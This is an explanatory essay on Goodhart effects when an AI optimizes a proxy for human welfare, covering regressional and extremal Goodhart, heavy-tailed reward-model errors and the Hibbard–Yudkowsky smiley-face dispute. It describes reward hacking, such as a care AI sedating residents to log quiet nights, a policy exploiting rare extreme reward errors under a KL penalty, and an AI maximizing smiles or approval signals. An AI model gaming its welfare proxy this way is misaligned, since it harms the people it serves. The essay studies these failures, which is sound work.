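# Extremal Goodhart effects when an AI optimizes a proxy for human welfare

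## What is a welfare proxy, and what does it mean to optimize it hard?

An AI system that tries to improve people's lives can't directly observe how well those lives are going, so it acts on a proxy, such as a survey score, the output of a network trained to predict human approval, or a concept of "people doing well" that formed inside the system during training. Such proxies tend to fail once someone optimizes for them. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. An extremal Goodhart effect is a form of this failure in which optimization pushes the world into conditions where the proxy and actual welfare no longer rise together.

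Suppose an AI that helps look after elderly people who live alone has the goal of keeping them well. Nobody gave it a definition of "well". It was trained on the records of many thousands of people and learned which signs distinguished those who were thriving, who laughed more, slept through the night, had visitors, and said they were content when asked. In an ordinary week these signs are a good guide. If the AI suggests that someone phone their sister, the call cheers them up and they say so. But a sedative also makes people sleep through the night, and someone who has noticed that "I'm content" ends the questioning may say it even when it isn't true. These gaps between the signs and actual well-being hardly matter when the AI chooses among a few things that a decent carer would do anyway, but they may determine its choice when it searches millions of possible plans for the one that produces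 the most signs of well-being.

True welfare, written V, is how well people's lives actually go, by whatever standard is correct. The welfare proxy, written U, is what the AI acts on in place of V, here its learned tally of signs. The reference distribution is the ordinary range of situations or plans in which the AI learned the proxy or someone checked it, here these homes, these weeks and the sort of thing that carers do. Any statement about a proxy's accuracy depends on a reference distribution, even if no one mentions it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) make it explicit in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They draw states of the world from a sampling distribution and ask how often the AI's valuation differs from the human one by more than some tolerance. Even if such differences are rare, the two valuations may still differ widely in states that the sample almost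 never contains.

### Three kinds of proxy

The oldest kind of welfare proxy is a written metric. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives the examples of GDP for welfare, test scores for education, and step counts for health. Anyone can read a written metric and argue about its flaws, and Neth distinguishes several. The metric may leave out features that matter, as a survey of the elderly would if it had no question about pain. It may include every feature that matters but weigh them badly. Or it may track something that has no value of its own but tends to accompany what people care about.

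A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score an AI's outputs. Raters compare pairs of answers, the network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers then train the AI to produce answers that the network scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a distinction common in this literature between a "gold" reward, which encodes what people really prefer and is never observed, and a proxy, which developers calibrate from a finite number of comparisons. No one can read a reward model like a survey form, but it is separate from the AI, so developers can keep a copy, test it, and decide how hard to train against it.

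The assistant in the example instead acts on a concept inside the AI. Cross and colleagues model this case. In their model, researchers train an agent, which develops its own value function. Before deploying the agent, they can check only that this function resembles the human one by some criterion. The optimization comes from the agent's own planning after these checks are over. Laboratory measurements of over-optimization come mostly from reward models, and how far they apply to internal concepts is disputed.

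### Shards, and what a small amount of care is aimed at

Shard theory is an account of how such a concept might come to influence what an AI does. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022, first as a theory of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, explains it with an example. You tell a joke, your friend smiles, and your brain's reward centre activates. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell the joke or to meet the friend at all. With repetition, you develop a "friendship shard", a learned influence on your decisions that is active only in certain contexts. This process doesn't require you to be trying to maximize any single quantity. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope discussed whether superhuman AI would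 be a ruthless, coherent optimizer or more like a mishmash of desires that different contexts bring out; shard theory predicts something closer to the mishmash. The theory remains a hypothesis, even about people. A later review, *Shard Theory*, compared it with psychology and neuroscience. It found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that the theory does not address top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local than it assumes.

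If an AI's values form piecemeal, as the theory holds, then training on many kind exchanges might leave it with a shard that cares about people, alongside many unrelated ones. Even a weak shard might be enough to make a very capable AI set something aside for us. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that even a tiny amount of care has to be exactly the right kind. An AI that prefers "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. Or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly every life form as a person and build a paradise for nematodes.

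Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and doubt that events would get even that far. The list shows that an AI could "care a little about humans" in many different ways, but not how likely training is to produce the bad ones. It also assumes that the AI pursues its version of care as far as possible. Turner denies this, arguing that an agent has no reason to turn its search against its own values. But the list establishes that "will it care about us?" is too coarse a question. A shard that responds to signs of contentment and a shard that responds to contentment would behave alike in the old person's kitchen, and the difference would matter only under optimization.

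### Two measures of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects outcomes for a high proxy score. The simplest such process is best-of-n, which draws n options from the reference distribution, scores each with U, and keeps the one with the highest score. For example, a language model can write n answers and a reward model can score them.

The number n is already a measure of pressure, but it applies only to this one procedure. A more general measure is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), which says how far an optimized distribution q has moved from the reference distribution p:

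D(q‖p) = average, over options y drawn from q, of ln( q(y) / p(y) )

If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n the calculation is short. Give each option its percentile u in the ranking by U, from 0 to 1. An ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, whereas the best of n draws has the density n·u^(n−1), because the other n−1 draws must all fall below it. The average of the logarithm of that density is

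ln n − (n−1)/n

which comes to 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100 and about 5.9 at n = 1,000. At n = 1,000,000 it is still only 12.8. To get a feeling for the scale, picking at random from the top one option in 368 would also move the distribution by 5.9 nats.

This formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers have treated it as exact. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, selection can at most make the better output certain, which is a move of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 1,000 the formula gives more than eight times that. The formula is close when the sampler is unlikely to draw the same option twice. At n = 1,000, this holds if every option has a probability far below one in a million, which is usually true of long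 texts and detailed plans.

The second measure of pressure comes from exponential reweighting. Multiply the probability of each option x by e^(kU(x)), then rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

q(x) = p(x)·e^(kU(x)) / Σ p(y)·e^(kU(y))

At k = 0 the reference distribution is unchanged, and as k grows, probability concentrates on the options with the highest scores. Cross and colleagues call this a Boltzmann optimizer and k its optimizing power. For example, a plan that no carer would ordinarily think of might have a one-in-a-million chance under the reference distribution and score one unit above all the others, which tie. At k = 10 its probability is about 2 percent. At k = 14 it is more than half, and at k = 20 it is 99.8 percent. A rare plan can therefore remain unlikely while k rises considerably, then quickly become the most likely choice.

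A standard form of training aims at exponential reweighting. Developers commonly train a model to maximize average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model. Beirami and colleagues note that the exact solution is the reweighted distribution with k = 1/β, so lowering β to loosen the penalty raises k. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* replaces the penalty with a budget, a cap on the divergence, and treats the size of the budget as the constraint on optimization pressure.

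KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of reward models, found clean trends within each method but warned against using KL divergence to compare methods. A change to the model that has nothing to do with reward still increases the divergence, while a very small change in the right place can alter behaviour a great deal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning, which modifies the model's parameters, produces much more divergence than best-of-n sampling. So training that reaches 20 nats does not necessarily select harder than sampling that reaches 6 nats. An AI that builds a plan step by step may be doing neither. For such an AI, n and k are models of its search that help us understand the problem, but we should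 not expect to measure them directly.

### Loss compared with what?

Welfare loss is how far V falls below a baseline after something has optimized U. Neth defines two versions with different baselines. "Ideal proxy loss" is V at the best attainable outcome minus V at the outcome that maximizes U. "Actual proxy loss" uses the starting point as the baseline instead. Since the starting point cannot be better than the best attainable outcome, the ideal loss is at least as large as the actual loss.

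Neth's toy example shows how far a proxy can diverge from true value. Value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, so each further unit of either takes twice the resources of the one before. The best feasible point has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy raises x to 4.25 and lowers y to 0, for a total value of 4.25. That is 2.4 below the best feasible total, regardless of the starting point. The change from the starting point varies. A world that began with 3 of each loses 1.75, while one that began with 2 of each gains 0.25.

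We can compare the outcome a misaimed AI produces with how well off people are now, or with the best outcome attainable. An AI could improve on the present and still fall far short of the best. To measure the size of either loss, we need V to be a scale on which differences in welfare are meaningful, but to say that the AI left people worse off than before, we only need V to rank the two outcomes. People with quite different theories of well-being may be able to agree on that ranking.

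### Garrabrant's four types

Scott Garrabrant identified four ways in which optimizing a proxy goes wrong, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) treated them more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high U also selects for error in U, so V at the chosen option predictably falls short of the score. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches conditions in which the old relation between U and V no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone raises U by some means other than improving V, as a carer would by filling in the contentment survey for a resident. In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent with its own aims exploits the selection on U, as a care home's owner might by coaching residents to smile when the inspector visits. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the types often occur together.

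The word "adversarial" can mislead here, because people also use it for a danger that involves no second agent. When an AI searches for the plan that scores highest on its own idea of welfare, it may find one that scores highly only because that idea is flawed. This is called adversarial plan search. In Garrabrant's scheme it belongs mostly with the extremal type, because the AI's own search leads it to plans for which its idea of welfare is wrong.

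## Why does the highest-scoring option tend to be worse than it looks?

A plan can score well because it would help people or because the score overestimates how much it would help, and the highest-scoring plan out of many usually scores well for both reasons. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, can occur even when the search is simple and the conditions are familiar, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. How much it matters depends on the distribution of the errors, especially how often very large ones occur.

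### Normal errors

Write the proxy as U = V + X, where X is the error. Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean zero. If a plan scores u, how much of that score is welfare? The probability density of each way of splitting u into welfare v and error u − v is proportional to

exp( −v² / (2·var(V)) − (u − v)² / (2·var(X)) )

As a function of v, this is another normal curve, so its peak is also its average. Setting the derivative to zero gives

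E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

If welfare and error have the same variance, welfare makes up half of any given score on average, and that share falls to a tenth when the error's variance is nine times as large.

Suppose an AI chooses the highest-scoring of n plans, and both variances equal 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest draw from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for ten draws, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million. Multiplying these figures by 1.41 gives the winner's average score, and its average true welfare is half that.

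| Plans searched | Score (U) of the winner | True welfare (V) of the winner | Disappointment (U − V) | V of the truly best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between the winner's score and its true welfare grows with the search, but so does its true welfare. At any n, the winner is expected to be no worse than an average plan, though it delivers only about 71 percent of the welfare of the best plan in the pool. Even a poor proxy helps in this model. If the error has nine times the variance of welfare, the highest-scoring of a million plans scores 15.4 and has a true welfare of only 1.5, but that is still more than the highest-scoring of a thousand would have.

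If errors were always normally distributed and independent of welfare, an AI should search as hard as it can but treat the highest score it finds as an overestimate.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In the simplest case, several options have exactly equal value, and each has an unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate is then the one with the highest error. The average overestimate is about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with thirty, according to a textbook calculation quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

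The optimizer's curse weakens as the true values of the options move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler thought before they corrected an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler 2007). When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation of error apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 they first reported. When the values lie three standard deviations apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 98 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.07.

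In these examples the decision maker chooses as well as the estimates allow, but expects too much from the choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, makes this point about decision trees, where the optimizer's decisions aren't necessarily bad but a naive estimate of their results is too high. An inflated estimate can still do damage if another decision depends on it. Suppose the highest-scoring of a million plans has a side effect that lowers welfare by 5 units, which the AI knows about and weighs separately. The plan's score of 6.9 makes it look worth that loss, but its true value is only 3.4, so the AI should have done nothing.

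The curse also leads to bad choices when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. Nine have very unreliable labels, which range from 36 to 60, and the tenth has a reliable label of 50. The box marked 60 looks best, but the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine. An AI's estimates probably vary in reliability too. It can judge a phone call to someone's sister fairly accurately because it has seen many such calls, but its estimate for a plan unlike anything in its training could be far off. Unusual plans will then make up a disproportionate share of the top scores, even if they are no better on average.

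Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction. Before looking at the estimates, the decision maker chooses a prior, a probability distribution for how good options of this kind tend to be. The decision maker then specifies how accurate each estimate is, uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's expected true value given the estimates, and picks the option with the highest expected value. If the distributions are normal, this means applying the formula above to each option with its own error variance. Suppose that the true values of plans have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A familiar plan with an estimate of 1.5 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 1.2. A strange plan with an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 4 has an expected true value of only 0.6, so the familiar plan is the better choice despite its lower estimate.

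Correcting the estimates removes the average disappointment if the prior and the error model are right. An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the estimates an option might have received, but it tends to be too high when someone has picked the option for its high estimate. The corrected figure is the average true value over all the cases in which these particular estimates turn up, so choosing on the basis of the estimates introduces no further bias.

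If the prior or the error model is wrong, the winner's curse returns. Suppose the error variance is 3 but the AI believes it is 1. It then halves every score when it should divide by four. It expects 1.5 from the highest-scoring of ten plans and gets 0.8, and it expects 4.9 from the highest-scoring of a million and gets 2.4. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in online experiments at Meta, where the company uses the same data to pick the best product change and to estimate its effect. The paper notes that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, arguably even more so after selection, and proposes a separate correction factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

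Meta can run more experiments to find out whether its corrected estimates were still too high. The essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that this calibration, and not Bayes' rule by itself, deals with regressional Goodhart. An estimator is calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by systematically moving them up or down according to their size. Bayesian updating guarantees this only if one of the hypotheses under consideration is true, an assumption called realizability. An AI's hypotheses about human welfare may all be false, since the world is far more complicated than any model that fits inside it. Calibration also comes from experience. An AI that has seen thousands of plans scoring 2 can learn how good such plans tend to be, but it may never have seen a plan scoring 7.

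According to the essay, hedging between several hypotheses about welfare may not be enough to protect an AI from this problem. Say the AI gives 60 percent to one account of welfare and 40 percent to another, and the second is correct. Plan A is worth 10 on both accounts. Plan B is worth 20 on the first and nothing on the second. The expected values are 10 and 12, so the AI chooses plan B and people get nothing. A commenter objects that this depends on how low the worst outcomes score. If the correct account assigns a very steep loss to giving up something essential, even a modest weight on that account would deter the AI. In the example, a value of −10 for plan B on the second account would bring its expected value down to 8. This is a reasonable defence against known disasters, but it works only if the outcome is a disaster under at least one of the AI's hypotheses.

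### When very large errors are common

So far the errors have been normal, and very large normal errors are extremely rare. If welfare and error each have variance 1, a plan that scores 10 is about 72 billion times as likely to get 5 from each as to have average welfare and an error of 10. Hard selection on a normal score therefore still brings in some welfare. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t, which means that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. By contrast with the normal case, when the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous.

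A small example shows the effect on V. Suppose half of all plans are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = −1). The error is always at least 1, and it exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x ≥ 1. Its variance is 0.75, slightly less than that of the normal error in the table. If we keep only plans that score above a cutoff, the share of good ones is as follows.

| Cutoff score | Fraction of plans kept | Share that are good | Average V |
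|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | about half | 96% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 | 77% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 65% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 51.5% | 0.03 |

Mild selection works very well, but strong selection undoes the benefit. To pass a cutoff of 100, a good plan needs an error of at least 99 and a bad plan needs one of at least 101. Errors that reach 101 are nearly as common as errors that reach 99, so a good plan is hardly more likely to pass than a bad one. If the errors were instead normal with variance 1, only about one in 100,000 of the plans in the top millionth would be bad.

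Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. Suppose V has a finite mean and the error X is independent of V. Suppose also that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and that its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's. Then as the cutoff rises, the expected V of the options that pass returns to its ordinary average. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that optimizing eventually gains nothing, not that it pushes expected V below the average. They also proved that if the error is independent and its tail falls off fast enough, and V has no upper limit, expected V rises without limit.

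Developers usually hope that a KL penalty will prevent such trouble. Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty can also fail when there is a heavy tail, because a model can raise its average score by very rarely doing something extreme. Suppose scores have the same 1/x³ tail, so that a score above 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance. A model that raises this chance to 1 in 100, and otherwise behaves as before, increases its average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead gives scores above a million a chance of 1 in 100,000, the average score still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, compared with about 1.4 for picking the best of ten answers. In the other 99,999 cases out of 100,000, the model's answers are no better than before, so average V hardly changes unless V itself has a heavy tail.

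For a heavy-tailed proxy, there is always a policy whose average score is as high as you like and whose divergence is as small as you like. Unlike the results about cutoffs and light tails, this result doesn't assume that error and welfare are independent. But it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely push both the score and the divergence up, and V might then rise as well. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Suppose a model can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the exploits get enormous scores, making them slightly rarer loses a lot of reward, while lowering quality loses little, so training with a fixed divergence target sacrifices quality.

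*Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests bounding the reward, but this has a drawback when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, has no incentive to prevent a large loss from becoming ruinous. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outcomes much more heavily. With a fixed limit on this divergence, the average proxy reward can't grow without bound. The proof covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws like the 1/x³ example, and it limits the inflation of U without guaranteeing anything about V.

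### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

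Sampling can't reach the far end of a distribution, so they also used a search algorithm to build token sequences that Starling would rate as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts. The chat model would almost never write that sequence, which has a log-probability of about −1,340. If the model produced it 1 percent of the time, the divergence would be 13.35 nats and the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Selecting high-scoring texts would raise the reward far more for the same divergence. The search therefore didn't find the exploit that the theorem describes, a large gain in average reward for little divergence, but one may still exist because there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences and no one can check them all.

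This is fairly good evidence against heavy tails in two modest reward models from 2023. It is weaker evidence about later models, and almost no evidence about a concept of welfare inside an AI, whose scores nobody has sampled in this way. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true performance eventually falls when a model optimizes hard against a reward model, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of V. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that make a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. In the earlier example, the sedative causes both the error and the harm, since it improves the record of quiet nights and leaves the person worse off.

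Dependence between V and the proxy's error can matter even when it looks harmless. Suppose that V is normal with variance 1, and that the proxy is exactly right except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. This proxy is at least as accurate as one that has the same error everywhere. But very high scores now come almost entirely from middling plans with large errors, because a plan that is really worth 7 is much rarer than a middling plan whose error raises its score to 7. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected V in this case as 0. It should be 1, because the better middling plans need slightly smaller errors to pass the cutoff. Their conclusion holds with either limit, because expected V would have risen without limit if the proxy had the same error everywhere.

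### Whether a higher score still means a better plan

Expected V measures how good the surviving plans are on average. We might also want to know whether, among plans that all score very highly, a higher score is still a reason to prefer one over another. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied this in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* by computing the correlation between proxy and goal within only the top-scoring fraction of options. Their main results assume that the error is independent of the goal.

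| True welfare | Error | Correlation among top scorers | Average V as selection increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls slowly towards 0 | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | Exactly 0 past a threshold | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | Turns negative, then approaches 0 | Rises, then falls back to the baseline |
| Power law | Lighter power law | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |
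| Power law | Much heavier power law | Turns negative, then approaches 0 | Rises, then falls |

When welfare and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, selecting more strictly on the proxy raises average welfare, even though the correlation between score and welfare among the selected plans falls toward zero. If both variances are 1, the correlation is 0.71 over all plans and about 0.18 within the top-scoring millionth. The plans in that group have nearly identical scores, so the scores are little help in predicting which of them are better, but the group's average welfare is far higher than the average for all plans.

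A negative correlation is more surprising, since the error is independent of how good the plan is. The good and bad plans from the earlier example show how it arises. With a 1/x³ tail, errors above a given value average one and a half times that value. At a cutoff of 100, the good plans that pass have errors above 99, which average 148.5, so their mean score is 149.5. The bad plans need errors above 101, which average 151.5, so their mean score is 150.5. Because the bad plans need larger errors to pass, they exceed the cutoff by more on average, and the higher scores among passing plans tend to belong to the worse plans.

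El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from the case of bounded welfare. If the ordinary correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, the selected fraction should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). This minimum is nearly half of all options for ρ = 0.9 and 14 percent for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few measures of human welfare could come close to. But the rule is only a warning about unfavourable cases, and much harder selection is safe under other distributions. In one of their examples with two power laws, the proxy and the goal have an ordinary correlation above 0.9999, and the reversal begins only when selection reaches roughly the top one in four million. A developer who tested that proxy on a hundred thousand options would very probably miss the reversal.

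If the proxy's error is independent of the goal V, heavy-tailed error can at worst return expected V to its baseline as selection increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without independence, expected V can fall without limit. In their example, the error has the same variance and an average of zero at every level of V, but its tail is slightly heavier where V is lower. As selection increases, more and more of the top scores therefore come from the worst options. Comparing the error's average and variance for good and bad options would not reveal the problem, since both are the same.

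Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependent errors in more detail. If the goal V and the error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, expected V keeps rising under selection, whatever the correlation between them. They call this the benign case. Under a joint normal distribution, the average relation between the proxy U and V is the same straight line everywhere, so a proxy that works in the middle also works at the extremes. Joint normality is a substantial assumption about human welfare, and no one can confirm it from ordinary cases alone.

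Their other example pairs an exponentially distributed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal to zero, its lowest possible value, whereas with an independent error it would have returned to its average of 1. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. So we need to know which plans get the large errors as well as whether the errors are heavy-tailed.

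### Measures of a good life

These models assume that there is one quantity V and that the proxy differs from it by some amount. With human well-being, people also disagree about what the quantity is, and the disagreement may not show in ordinary cases. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), Scott Alexander suggests that we learn the word "happiness" from examples, such as an unhappy prisoner and a happy millionaire, that fit several rules equally well. One person may have learned a rule about quality of life, and another a rule about positive emotion. They agree about nearly everyone they meet, and each assumes that the other means the same thing, but the two rules give different answers in extreme cases. Alexander thinks morality is the clearest example of this. People whose moral principles agree about theft and kindness may disagree completely about what an ideal future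 would contain.

This differs from random error because each person applies their own rule accurately. But the scores can show the same pattern, with a strong correlation in the middle and different options at the top. If an AI learns about welfare from examples of ordinary lives, those examples may not determine which rule it learns, and the result of a search for the best possible life could depend almost entirely on that rule.

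*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* disputes that positive emotion and meaning are closely related measures. It argues that they are negatively correlated throughout their range, because the most meaningful lives consist of constant struggle against adversity for an important goal. If so, an AI that maximized one would reduce the other from the start, not only at the extremes. But its claim that each unit of meaning removes a unit of positive emotion is implausibly exact, and a person with close friends and satisfying work seems to have more of both than someone with neither.

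We should expect diverging tails in country rankings based on surveys that ask people how they rate their lives, how often they feel joy, and whether their lives have meaning. Different countries are likely to lead on these measures even if the measures agree well. Suppose that life evaluation and positive emotion were normally distributed across 150 countries, with a correlation of 0.8. The country in first place for life evaluation would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean on that measure and about 2.1 on positive emotion. It would still do very well on positive emotion, but some other country would usually score higher.

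Such a ranking would therefore illustrate little beyond regressional Goodhart. It covers only 150 or so existing societies, which people shaped for many different reasons, whereas an AI might choose among millions of possible arrangements, including many that no society has ever tried. None of the survey measures is V, so a gap between two of them doesn't show how far either is from true welfare. The ranking also compares different countries at one time, whereas optimization changes a country. If places with high life evaluation also have plenty of joy, it may be because both depend on health and friendship, but a government could still find ways to raise the survey answer without affecting health or friendship.

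## What goes wrong when optimization leaves familiar conditions?

In regressional Goodhart, noise gives the plans that rank highest on a proxy better scores than they deserve, but in the simplest models of noise the relation between proxy and welfare is the same everywhere. In an extremal Goodhart effect, the relation itself changes. Height is a fair guide to ability at basketball. A coach who recruits a stranger because he is seven feet tall will probably be somewhat disappointed, a regressional effect that arises because height is only one of the things that make a good player. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk. A coach who had measured thousands of players and corrected carefully for noise would still have expected Wadlow to be better than any of them, because nobody in the sample had a body that worked like his.

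A proxy's failure in unfamiliar conditions is an extremal Goodhart effect when the conditions are unfamiliar because optimization has pushed the proxy to an extreme value. An unusually hot summer can also make a sleep tracker misleading, but that isn't a Goodhart effect because nobody was optimizing anything.

### A boundary outside the data

In Scott Garrabrant's example of the effect, a proxy U and a goal V follow a joint normal distribution, except that no point outside a circle is possible. Suppose U and V each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the circle has radius 5. For each n, the table gives the value of U that only one option in n exceeds, and the average V of options with that value of U.

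| Options searched (n) | Score (U) | Average V | Average V if there were no circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 million | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 trillion | 4.8 | 1.2 | 5.6 |

In small searches the circle makes almost no difference. On average V is 0.8 times U, and that line stays inside the circle until U reaches about 3.9. Beyond that, V can't exceed √(25 − U²), which is 2.2 at U = 4.5 and 0 at U = 5. Average V therefore peaks at about 2.7 and then falls. The option with the highest possible score has a V of 0, the same as the average for a randomly chosen option, so an unlimited search gains nothing. With a boundary of a different shape, the highest-scoring option could be far worse than average.

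Ordinary data would hardly reveal the boundary. Without the boundary, only about one option in 5,000 would lie outside the circle, so a developer who checked a thousand options would probably find a strong correlation and no sign of trouble. A more accurate proxy wouldn't solve the problem. With a correlation of 0.99, V would rise further before it fell, but the highest-scoring option would still have U = 5 and V = 0.

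The decline is slow here because the options are random draws. An AI that improves a plan step by step doesn't depend on lucky draws and could move along the edge of the circle to the highest score.

### Smiling faces

The best-known dispute about such a failure began with Bill Hibbard's early proposal for making AI care about people. *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) suggested that simple machines first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as the reward that shapes their behaviour. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with this reward would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces.

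In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a smiling human face, which even simple neural networks can learn to do.

In an email thread headed *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would wish. Suppose an AI is trained on three human smiles as positive examples and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative ones. Later it encounters new smiles, along with galaxies, nanofactories and smiley faces. A rule that accepts only human smiles and a rule that also accepts smiley faces both fit the training data perfectly. An AI that follows the second rule may distinguish smiley faces from human smiles as well as a person can, and more computing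 power would not lead it to adopt the first rule.

Detecting that a case is unusual is not enough either, because a real smile may also look unlike the training examples if the person has severe facial burns.

Yudkowsky argues that people wouldn't correct the mistake during training because a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has reason to tell it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, a few developers' frowns count for very little next to an enormous number of smiley faces. In Garrabrant's example, this corresponds to all the training data lying well inside the circle.

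Hibbard had already replaced hard-wired recognition with a two-layer design. One set of learning processes would recognize people and their happiness, with agreement from people as its reward, and would keep learning as the world changed. Another set would learn how to behave, with the happiness recognized by the first set as its reward. Hibbard argued that people agree about most classifications (practically everyone agrees that a smiley face isn't a human being), which is how they understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn this consensus.

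In an earlier round of the dispute, Hibbard (2003) compared the process to a baby's love for its mother. That love begins with touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and these simple values become connected to a much richer understanding of her. Hibbard loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but he never wanted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

Yudkowsky replied that the two-layer design has the same problem one level up. If agreement from people is the reward, tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement. Hibbard asked him to test the argument against a stronger design, in which the AI recognizes emotions as accurately as people do, gives more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and treats a dead person as maximally unhappy. Yudkowsky thought such refinements did not address the problem.

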